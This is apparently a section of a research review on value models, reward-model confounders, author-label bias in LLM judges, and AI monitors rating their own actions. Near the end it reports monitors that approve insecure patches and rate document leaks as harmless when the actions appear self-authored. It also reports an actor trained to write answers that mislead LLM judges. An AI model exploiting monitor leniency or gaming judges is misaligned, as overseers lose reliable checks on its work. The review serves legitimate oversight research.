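*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal states to predict whether its answer will be correct, 48 tokens into the reasoning and before the model has stated an answer. These predictions reached an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for predictions from surface features of the text, though only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. Across questions, the internal states did not beat every predictor that read the visible text. They still had some predictive value when comparing two answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty cannot explain.

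### V0 and the actor's record

Critics and P(IK) predictors store information about one actor in their weights, so they need retraining when the actor changes. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the actor in the value model's input. The model receives a new problem and a record of 256 other problems, including whether the actor solved each one. It predicts the actor's success rate on the new problem before the actor takes its first step. A developer can score a different actor by supplying that actor's record, without retraining the model.

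An embedding model turns each problem into a list of numbers, and a small adapter, the only part that needs training, condenses the list into features. TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, then treats the record as a table of features and outcomes and predicts the outcome for the new problem.

To produce training data, Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran GRPO on three models, with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They saved a checkpoint every 1,024 samples, which gave about 247 checkpoints per architecture, and measured each checkpoint's success on a problem as the average of ten attempts. The data therefore pairs the same problem with many actors of different strengths.

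The experiments separately test how well the value model predicts which problems a given checkpoint will solve, measured by AUC, and how well it identifies which of two checkpoints does better on the same problem. The table gives results for problems that never appeared in training, with an ordinary critic for comparison.

| Actor | Comparing problems: critic | Comparing problems: V0 | Comparing checkpoints: critic | Comparing checkpoints: V0 |
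|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.560 | 0.710 | 46.7% | 89.5% |
| 4B | 0.512 | 0.689 | 30.4% | 80.4% |
| 7B | 0.527 | 0.693 | 50.7% | 84.0% |

V0 clearly beats the critic, but it is much better at comparing checkpoints than at comparing problems. Its AUC was about 0.9 in an easier test, where the same problems could have appeared in its training data, so some of that higher score probably came from memorization.

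The gap matters because a value model can compare checkpoints without using the problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues call this the *context shortcut*. Suppose half the training examples come from an actor that succeeds 90% of the time and half from one that succeeds 10% of the time. A model that always predicts 50% has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that uses only the actor's record, and predicts 90% or 10%, cuts the loss to 0.47 bits. It would do well at comparing the two actors, but its AUC for comparing problems would be 0.5.

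To discourage the shortcut, the V0 paper adds a ranking objective that compares two problems under the same record, one that the actor solved and one that it didn't. Any bonus V0 gives for a strong record applies to both problems and cancels out. The improvement was small, with AUC rising from 0.686 with the ordinary objective alone to 0.705 with both. The ranking objective alone reached only 0.578, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

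The shortcut is easy to see when the record of past results is short. With 32 results, the AUC was 0.538, close to guessing, yet V0 still picked the better checkpoint 76.5% of the time. With 512 results, the AUC rose to 0.733 and V0 picked the better checkpoint 85.6% of the time. A few dozen results are enough to tell roughly how strong an actor is, but not what it is good at, which takes hundreds.

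Zhang, Yao and colleagues used the predictions in two ways. During training, they gave more attempts to problems where the actor was likely to succeed on some attempts and fail on others. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 50.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 44.6% when they allocated attempts by success rates from the previous pass through the data, and 41.0% with ordinary GRPO. On the easier MATH500 problems, allocating by the previous pass's success rates worked slightly better, scoring 90.9% against 90.4%.

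The other use was *routing*, or choosing a model for each question. With 11 open models and 12 benchmarks, V0 achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than two competing routers. Each record contained scores that combined success and price, instead of successes and failures, so that V0 could account for cost. But one of the 11 models, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. When cost doesn't matter, a router could do well by always choosing that model, so the routing results are weaker evidence that V0 can assess individual questions.

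### Checking the prediction against fresh attempts

V0 can be badly wrong on unfamiliar problems. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, therefore combine its prediction with a few fresh attempts. Their baseline is

w × (average of k fresh attempts) + (1 − w) × (V0's prediction)

with rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure. On this scale, chance variation gives the average of k attempts a variance of at most 1/k. If the squared gap between the average and the prediction is no larger than 1/k, the method treats the gap as chance and sets w to 0. Otherwise it treats the excess over 1/k as an estimate of V0's squared error, and sets w to that excess divided by the whole squared gap.

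Suppose V0 predicts a 90% success rate, which is 0.8 on this scale, and the actor makes four attempts. If three succeed, the average is 0.5 and the squared gap is 0.09, below the limit of 0.25, so the baseline stays at 90%. If only two succeed, the average is 0 and the squared gap is 0.64. The weight w is then 0.39/0.64, or about 0.61, and the baseline drops to about 66%. The disagreement also triggers more attempts, up to 16.

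On six mathematics tests, this method learned faster than GRPO and improved some final scores by over 10%. Without the extra attempts, it still beat GRPO with 16 attempts per problem while using only four or eight. With one or two, training failed to converge. With so few attempts, a single failure is enough to override a correct prediction of a 90% chance of success, and the baseline is then based on almost no data.

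The theoretical argument for the method assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on the attempt being scored. This is true of V0's prediction, but the average of the fresh attempts includes that attempt, so the assumption fails whenever w is above zero.

### Reading the prediction from the actor

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, May 2026) introduced POISE, which needs no record of past results. POISE predicts success with a linear *probe*, a weighted sum of values from inside the actor. These values are the actor's internal activations at the end of the problem and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of its uncertainty about the tokens it generated. The actor computes them anyway, so refitting the probe at every training step takes very little compute.

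Choi and colleagues have the actor attempt each problem twice and set each attempt's baseline from the activations of the other. They do this because an attempt's own activations also carry information about how well it went. A baseline set from them would tend to be high for good attempts and low for bad ones, and subtracting it would remove part of what the actor should learn. On seven mathematics tests, actors trained with the paired method averaged 50.1%, compared with 40.7% when each attempt supplied its own baseline and 49.3% for PPO with a full critic.

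The paper states that the probe predicts the value of the problem and doesn't verify the reasoning, even though it reads activations from the reasoning. This is because the probe is trained to predict the reward of the other attempt.

Two attempts per problem also leave room for more problems in each batch. For a total of B attempts, with m at each problem, the variance of the gradient is

(W + m × P) / B

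where W is the variation between attempts at the same problem and P the variation between problems. With an equally good baseline, fewer attempts per problem therefore mean less noise. Across 17 benchmarks in several fields, POISE averaged 58.1% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that used eight attempts per problem, averaged 56.8%. Using the other attempt's actual reward as the baseline gave 56.4%, so the probe's prediction was worth about 1.7 points.

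A developer can give V0 any actor's record, even when only the actor's answers are available. A POISE probe, by contrast, needs access to the actor's activations and works only for the actor it was fitted to.

### What the actor input changes

Making the actor an input addresses the part of the error that Qiao and colleagues traced to a change of solver. V0 needs only a few hundred past results to switch to a new actor, far fewer than the continuations needed to refit a step grader, but it scores only whole problems. A developer can also see how its predictions depend on the actor by entering the same problem with two actors' records and comparing the predictions.

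The prediction still doesn't show whether a step is correct. Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe a geometry problem about complex numbers on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model begin with essentially the same correct derivation. Both find that the solutions lie on a line or a circle, and then need the shortest distance to a given point. The larger model works out that the point is inside the circle and subtracts two lengths, while the smaller one switches to trigonometry and fails to solve the problem. The researchers put the value of the shared opening near 1 for the larger model and near 0 for the smaller, and conclude that a value model needs information about the actor. Because the value depends on the actor, it can't serve as a grade for the opening, which is correct in both cases.

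*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) estimates a value at every token, using language models' ability to learn from examples in their input, but it still defines value as a given policy's probability of success. For the three partial solutions in the running example, a perfect value model of this kind would reproduce either the weak solver's success rates or the strong solver's, depending on its input. Neither set of scores shows that A and C are correct and B is wrong.

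Comparing the two sets would give a developer some evidence of whether a step is wrong. The sign error in B lowers the weak solver's chances from 40% to 5% and the strong solver's from 91% to 90%, while the correct step in A lowers only the weak solver's. But a valid step towards a dead end could also lower every solver's chances, and a one-point drop is smaller than the errors of any value model described here.

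## Checkers faced with more capable writers

V0 learns about an actor from a record of the actor's past results. An evaluator that sees only a written answer can still pick up cues about who wrote it from the style. If the evaluator learned from the successes and failures of many authors, it can learn to reward cues that don't make an answer correct.

### How skill gets into the score

Suppose a developer trains an evaluator on equal numbers of answers from strong and weak solvers. The strong solvers' answers are correct 90% of the time and terse 80% of the time. The weak solvers' answers are correct 30% of the time and terse 20% of the time. Within each group, terse answers are correct exactly as often as long ones. The table counts 100 answers from each group.

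| Solvers | Terse answers | Terse and right | Long answers | Long and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Weak | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Both | 100 | 78 | 100 | 42 |

Terse answers succeed 78% of the time and long ones 42%, so an evaluator that looked only at length would predict accurately for this mixture. Skill is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both terseness and success that makes the two appear connected.

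If the developer uses this score to train a weak solver, the solver can raise its score most easily by writing tersely. Its average score starts at 49%, because the fifth of its answers that are terse score 78% and the rest score 42%. Once all its answers are terse, the average is 78%, but only 30% of them are right. The solver might even make more mistakes if it stops writing out its working. Using the score to choose among several of its answers doesn't help either, and more data from the same mixture of solvers would only make the estimates of 78% and 42% more precise.

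Real evaluators also read the content, and a cue like terseness matters most when they can't check that content well. Suppose an evaluator never rejects a right answer and catches half of the wrong ones. When it finds no error, the best estimate is that a terse answer is right 88% of the time and a long one 59%. If it catches 95% of wrong answers, the estimates rise to 99% and 94%.

*DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confidence markers and template-like phrases among the superficial features that reward models learn to favor. Some recent reward models favor terse answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) started with correct and incorrect answers to grade-school math problems, with both sets averaging under 200 words. When they had a language model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words, several of the newest reward models chose the correct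 answer less often. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' attempts to remove an older preference for long answers, so it isn't evidence that the reward models had learned to associate terseness with skill.

### Fifteen checkers and fifteen writers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how the writer's ability affects a checker. Fourteen open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o each served as both writer and checker. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. The checker received a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

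Strong writers make most of their errors on hard problems, which could make those errors look harder to detect than they are. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every writer had answered wrongly at least once, and compared one wrong answer per writer on each problem. They matched the right answers in the same way.

Most checkers accepted over 70% of right answers from any writer, and acceptance approached 100% for the strongest writers. As writers became more capable, detection of wrong answers fell much more steeply than acceptance of right answers rose. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Detection fell in all three subject areas and for nearly all checkers, even when the checkers were models trained to reason at length or the prompt told the checker to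 solve the problem itself first.

Suppose a weak solver is right 30% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer. At these rates, it also accepts 32% of the weak solver's wrong answers and 83% of the strong solver's. Of the answers it accepts, 57% of the weak solver's and 92% of the strong solver's are right. Accepted answers from the strong solver are still more trustworthy, but checking raises the share that are right by only two percentage points, compared with 27 for the weak solver.

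A developer can use this by pairing a weaker writer with a good checker. On a set of moderately easy math problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues then had another language model search 98,782 of the wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. More capable writers made fewer of these errors. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1 instead of 13/18. The checker rejected this solution, but anyone could have spotted the contradiction without working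 out the probability.

### Signs of competence or harder errors

One explanation for the fall in detection is that strong writers' remaining errors are harder to find. The count of surface errors supports this, because a checker that rejects a self-contradictory answer is judging the work, which is faulty no matter who wrote it.

Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which may add to the difficulty. If their own solution is wrong, they can reject a right answer. When GPT-4o rejected right answers to hard problems, its reasoning contained a mistake of this kind 39.1% of the time. Checkers will also accept a wrong answer if they have made the same mistake as the writer, and many checkers probably make the same mistakes as strong writers.

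Alternatively, the checker may treat polished, coherent writing as evidence that the answer is right. It would then be more lenient towards all of a strong writer's answers, which fits both the rise in accepted right answers and the fall in rejected wrong ones. Errors that are harder to spot wouldn't alone explain the rise. But the rise was small, and it may have occurred because strong writers explain their right answers more clearly.

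Surface errors don't show whether a checker is judging the writer or the work, because they are both real mistakes and signs of a weak writer. The checkers were general-purpose models following a prompt, not evaluators trained on many solvers' outcomes, and the main prompt told them to ignore length and formatting. They may still have learned elsewhere to trust polished writing, but the calculation about terse and long answers doesn't describe how these checkers were made.

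Fein and colleagues changed the signs of competence more directly by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers, which they then scored with five reward models. When the correct answer included this phrase, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt.

Polished reasoning can also hide how a model found its answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) examines solutions that reach the correct answer only because the prompt contains a hint. The model works backwards from the leaked answer, and its reasoning often looks more fluent and convincing than genuine reasoning. Leading reward models tended to give these solutions higher scores.

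Signs of competence therefore affect some evaluators. But harder errors are the better-supported explanation for the drop from 68% to 17%, because Zhou and colleagues measured a change in the errors themselves. Their experiment doesn't show how much the checkers' trust in polished writing contributed to the drop, since it never paired the same error with both a strong and a weak writer.

### Recognizing which model wrote the answer

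Many reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The two answers often come from different models, so a reward model can partly predict the marks by recognizing which model wrote each answer.

In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well knowing which model generated each of two videos predicts which one people prefer. They built a predictor that receives only the names of the two generators and picks the one that usually wins. It agreed with people 74% to 78% of the time on three benchmarks. VideoReward, the reward model with the best average score on the paper's own tests, agreed 51% to 73% of the time.

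VideoReward may also have learned how well each generator usually does. On a benchmark with four generators, it overrated the two that appeared in its training data and underrated the two that didn't. People chose CogVideo in 28% of its comparisons, but VideoReward's scores implied that it would win 41%, close to its 45% win rate in a benchmark related to the training data. But with only four generators, this split between familiar and unfamiliar generators would arise by chance one time in eight.

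Authorship is just as easy to exploit in text. *Style over Substance* (2026) studies preferences between descriptions of emotions written by different systems. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time. Predicting the preferences only from which systems wrote the two descriptions scored 65.5, compared with 66.5 and 66.8 for two judges trained for the task. Predicting them from length alone scored 56.1.

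These results show that a high score on such a benchmark can't distinguish an evaluator that judges the work from one that recognizes its author. The preferences could still be right, since the better system's name should predict which answer people prefer.

Fein and colleagues looked for the same effect in reward models for text, including the leading one on a popular benchmark. They took ten language models and calculated the probability each assigned to a given answer, compared with the median of the others. A high value means the answer is unusually typical of that language model. Across 4,800 answers, the correlation between this value and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the rewards rank the answers, and 0.4 for 16%. Some of this correlation may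 reflect quality, because answers that resemble a good model's may be better. Fein and colleagues consider the sensitivity hard to remove because it is entangled with the content of the answers.

Li and colleagues instead remove the confounder from five of their eight kinds of training pair, in which both videos come from the same generator and differ in one chosen property. For example, they cut a video into six segments and shuffle them, which people notice every time. VideoReward scored the original higher in only 60.8% of such pairs, but in 89.5% after further training on all eight kinds. A similar reward model lost at most 1.9 points on three benchmarks of human preferences when trained without the pairs that mix generators, so most of what it learned didn't depend on comparing different generators.

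The same remedy would work for the terse and long answers. If every pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same solver, terseness no longer predicts which is right. But pairing can't remove a cue that varies with correctness within one solver's answers. If a solver writes more fluently when its answer is right, the evaluator would still learn to favor fluency.

### When the writer changes during training

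Training an actor on comparisons between two models can teach it the preferred model's style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies direct preference optimization, a method that trains an actor on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In grade-school math answers, a marker placed before the final result strongly predicted which answer was preferred. The paper concludes that the marker tracked which model wrote the answer, not whether the answer followed instructions, and links such stylistic shortcuts to worse performance after training. It proposes drawing the pairs from a wider range of models so that style is less closely tied to preference.

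Using a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Developers often choose one by its score on a benchmark of other models' answers, but *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warned that a higher score doesn't necessarily lead to a better model after training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that the result of training depends on how the reward model and the actor are related.

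They used 17 reward models to train the same actor, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, with PPO. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the actor before training. The table leaves out three very low-scoring reward models. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other. Before training, the actor scored 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

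| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After training the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training questions | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with other training questions | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among the actor's answers, but they barely improved the actor in training. Tulu and Llama Instruct, which Malik and colleagues describe as different lineages, share a base model and differ in their later training.

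The best-of-16 results make it unlikely that these reward models couldn't judge Tulu's writing. The problem appeared only when the actor was being trained to raise its score. Style may be part of the reason. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own base model, or from its lineage, slightly higher than other reward models do, so a reward model built on Llama Instruct might push the actor towards Llama's style instead of better answers. Fein and colleagues also suggest that sensitivity to style could partly explain the result. But nobody tested this on the trained actors, and only three of the reward models came from Llama Instruct. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that training depends on both a reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary between the actor's answers.

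In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale followed actors through training. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others had learned to reason first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. All of them learned from existing answers by a pool of language models, not from answers the actors wrote during training.

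Judges with and without reasoning performed similarly on new answers from the same pool. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8. Judges with reasoning scored 89.3 at 8 billion parameters and 85.9 at 4 billion.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges' scores to train three actors. Judges without reasoning eventually gave most actors the highest possible score, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same actors rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. When the actors were trained with reasoning judges, even the 4-billion-parameter one, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning grading criteria written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the actors still fell.

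A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of writers therefore poorly predicts how it will score a writer that adapts to it. One would expect this from a judge that relies on cues like terseness, which an actor can copy without improving. But the experiment doesn't identify what the actors exploited in the judges that didn't use reasoning, so signs of competence are only one possibility.

The reasoning judges' better results were also partly misleading. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of the most successful actors, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to write answers that mislead language-model judges. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also gave this actor high marks. A second judge's agreement is therefore weak evidence that an actor has really improved, because the same answers can mislead both judges.

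## Judges and monitors that know whose work they are scoring

Strong writers usually produce better work, so comparing writers can't easily show whether a judge is responding to the work or to its author. Some researchers therefore keep the text fixed and change only the stated author. A judge that scores only the work should then give the same score whichever author is named.

### Changing the name on the text

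Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write 200-word blog posts for the same ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts under four conditions: with no model names, with the correct names, and with two sets of wrong names. The judges picked the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

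Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time when they had no label, 11% when they carried its own name, and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude picked its own posts 60% of the time under its own name and 18% under Gemini's. Across the experiment, false labels moved these preference scores by up to 50 percentage points but the quality ratings by at most 12. This may be because a small change in how a judge rates two similar posts can change which one it picks.

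The judges seem to have responded more to the models' reputations than to whether the work was their own, since Gemini marked itself down. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because there were only ten titles.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) replaced brand names with general descriptions. They gave six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after each pair said who wrote each text, for example a human and a language model. The researchers then swapped the descriptions and measured how much more often the first text won when it was attributed to the human than when it was attributed to the model.

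For GPT-4o, the shift was 6 percentage points on the factual answers and 16 on the stories. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 45 points on the stories. The judges generally preferred humans to language models and language models to unknown sources. Human experts ranked above all of these, but the paper reports that result only for GPT-4o on factual answers, where the shift relative to an unknown source was 18 points for the "expert" label and 7 for the "human" label.

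The judges also had to give a short reason for each choice, and they mentioned the source in at most 2% of cases. But when the labels described the authors as educated or uneducated, Qwen3-235B mentioned this in 76% of its reasons for the factual answers. Someone auditing the judges by reading their reasons would therefore catch some label effects but miss nearly all of the source's effect.

Labels stating the author's gender had no consistent effect. Perhaps judges respond mainly to labels that suggest something about quality, although training against discrimination could also explain this.

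### Whether judges prefer their own work

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical conversations, the share of competing conversations that a Claude Opus model ranked below its own rose from 51.6% to 88.4% as its conversations improved. The model nevertheless scored its own work more harshly than outside judges did. Still, the study's estimates of self-preference were positive for all eight models at all four conversation lengths.

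Judges can also appear to favor their own answers because they are unsure. A judge that can't tell which of two answers to a hard question is right will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this uncertainty. On MATH500, the correction reduced one measure of self-preference from 46.6% to 18.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 16.2% to −7.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models share a preference for machine-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

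*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten language models were each given a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and asked to choose 20 that would make a good story. Each model did this 30 times, then judged all 300 selections on seven-point scales without knowing which model had made each one.

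Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied, judges preferred their own selections by an average of 0.003 points. Including those two judges raised the average to 0.18 points.

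This result doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary text, where a judge can recognize its own style. Chae and colleagues suspect that the lists gave the judges too weak a signal to recognize their own choices. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favored their own outputs more when they correctly recognized them.

Chae and colleagues then added labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one made by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly the same. They showed the judge each selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half the labels were false. Across 4,800 ratings, selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale than those labeled as another model's. Actual authorship changed the score by only 0.02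 points.

Six judges gave higher scores to selections labeled "own" than to unlabeled ones, and lower scores to those labeled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own", while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other". Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two judges whose scores hardly varied, lowered its scores under both labels.

The effect recurred when the same ten judges scored 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. An "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1, so the judges didn't treat the label as a sign that the work was better in every way.

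### Filenames and other small effects

Later studies with newer models found smaller effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of four texts he had written, and changed only the filename. The filename was either neutral or ended in "from" and the name of a person or an AI system. Each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

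Adding an AI system's name lowered the average score by 0.09 points out of 10 for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude. The effects on some individual texts were larger. Claude scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the file carried its own name than when it carried a rival's. It scored an article about chess in Wales 0.49 points lower under its own name than under a rival's.

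Popov repeated the experiment with 90 texts that the three AI systems had written, collecting 25,920 scores. All three judges now scored texts labeled with an AI system's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts labeled with a person's name. Over 60% of the variation due to labels was consistent from text to text for GPT and Gemini, but only 18% was for Claude.

The second experiment also measured self-preference without labels. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how good each writer was, Popov found that Gemini scored its own texts 0.55 points too high and GPT scored its own 0.34 too high, while Claude scored its own 0.28 too low. For all three, these differences were larger than the effect of adding the judge's own name to its own text, which was 0.16 for Gemini and 0.02 for the others. So some judges do seem to favor their own writing in full prose, and hiding the writer's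 name wouldn't prevent this.

Other tests also found that stated authorship had little effect on scores. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, graded 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither meaningfully favored code attributed to its own company. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of an Anthropic safety report, telling Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed the model's ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. Newer models may be less sensitive to labels, but the studies differ in tasks and methods, so they don't establish a trend.

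### Monitors that rate their own actions

An evaluator can also tell who wrote a text from where the text appears in a conversation. Developers often have an agent check its own work, such as by reviewing code it has just written or rating the risk of an action before taking it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this role, presenting the same action in three ways.

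- In the *user turn* condition, a new conversation begins with a user's message that contains the action and asks for a rating. Nothing suggests that the model took the action.
- In the *earlier assistant turn* condition, the action appears as the model's own previous message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the *same turn* condition, the action and the rating are part of a single response by the model.

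Khullar and colleagues used four datasets of coding and computer tasks. In the first, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In the second, comments hidden in the code encouraged models to write something insecure. They kept the cases where the models did so and asked how risky the patch was and whether to approve it. The third had 200 prewritten computer scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, an assistant handling company email faced replacement and could leak confidential documents.

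On the first dataset, GPT-5 distinguished its own working patches from its broken ones with an AUC of 0.99 when they appeared in a user turn. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the same patches appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and to 0.89 when they appeared in the same assistant turn as the rating. Given one working patch and one broken patch, GPT-5 would rank them wrongly about 1 time in 100 when they appeared in a user turn and 11 times in 100 when they appeared in the same turn as the rating. The AUC fell because GPT-5's ratings rose mostly for the broken patches.

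The bias also affected safety decisions. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared to be its own. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating didn't consistently reduce the bias.

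When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUC was 0.99 even when the patches appeared as its own earlier messages, so the format alone did no harm in this case. Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions by other models or people. Such a test can mislead them, because the monitor would look nearly perfect but might do much worse on its own actions. However, the bias also appeared in the 200 prewritten scenarios, where none of the monitors had produced the action.

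Khullar and colleagues call the effect of explicit labels weak because it was much smaller than the effect of the patch's place in the conversation. When a user's message named the model itself, another model or nobody in particular as the author of an insecure patch, each monitor's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a 10-point scale. Chae and colleagues found a shift of about 0.7 points on the same scale, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

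### Why monitors go easier on themselves

A general belief in its own competence does not explain the monitor's ratings well. If that belief were enough, telling the monitor that it wrote the patch should have had a similar effect to putting the patch in its own turn. The belief would also raise the estimated chance of success for every patch, so working patches would still rank above broken ones. The ranking might suffer a little if many ratings bunched at the top of the scale, but the monitor mainly raised its ratings of broken patches.

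Another explanation is that the model tries to stay consistent with what it has already done. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then gave it advice attributed to a fictional second model and asked for a final answer. Gemma's first answer stayed visible in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the other half.

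Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence, even though it added no new information about the city. Three larger models, including GPT-4o, also tended to keep a visible answer.

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different language model, and the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. To check that Gemma wasn't simply copying the visible answer, they gave it an easy task, saying which of two numbers was even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own.

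These were short multiple-choice questions, so the results don't prove that consistency explains a monitor's rating of a software patch. But the explanation fits the finding that a monitor's bias is usually strongest for actions it produced itself. The bias can appear even when the model didn't choose the action freely. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the monitor study, reports that models forced to click on a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

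A simpler possibility is that the monitor sees the text twice, when producing the action and again when rating it, and the repetition makes the text seem more acceptable. This is the weakest of the three explanations because the patch appears only once in the published prompt for code correctness, where the user asks the model to rate the patch above. Repetition also wouldn't explain why the same format made no difference when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code. Showing a patch twice within a user's message and checking whether the rating rises would test this directly.

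In a related effect, models correct an error less often when it appears in their own reply than when it appears in a user's message, even if they didn't write it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted the same error in one place or the other, then let the model continue. Tsui calls the proportional loss in accuracy when the error is in the model's reply the *blind spot*. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 21% when it is in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

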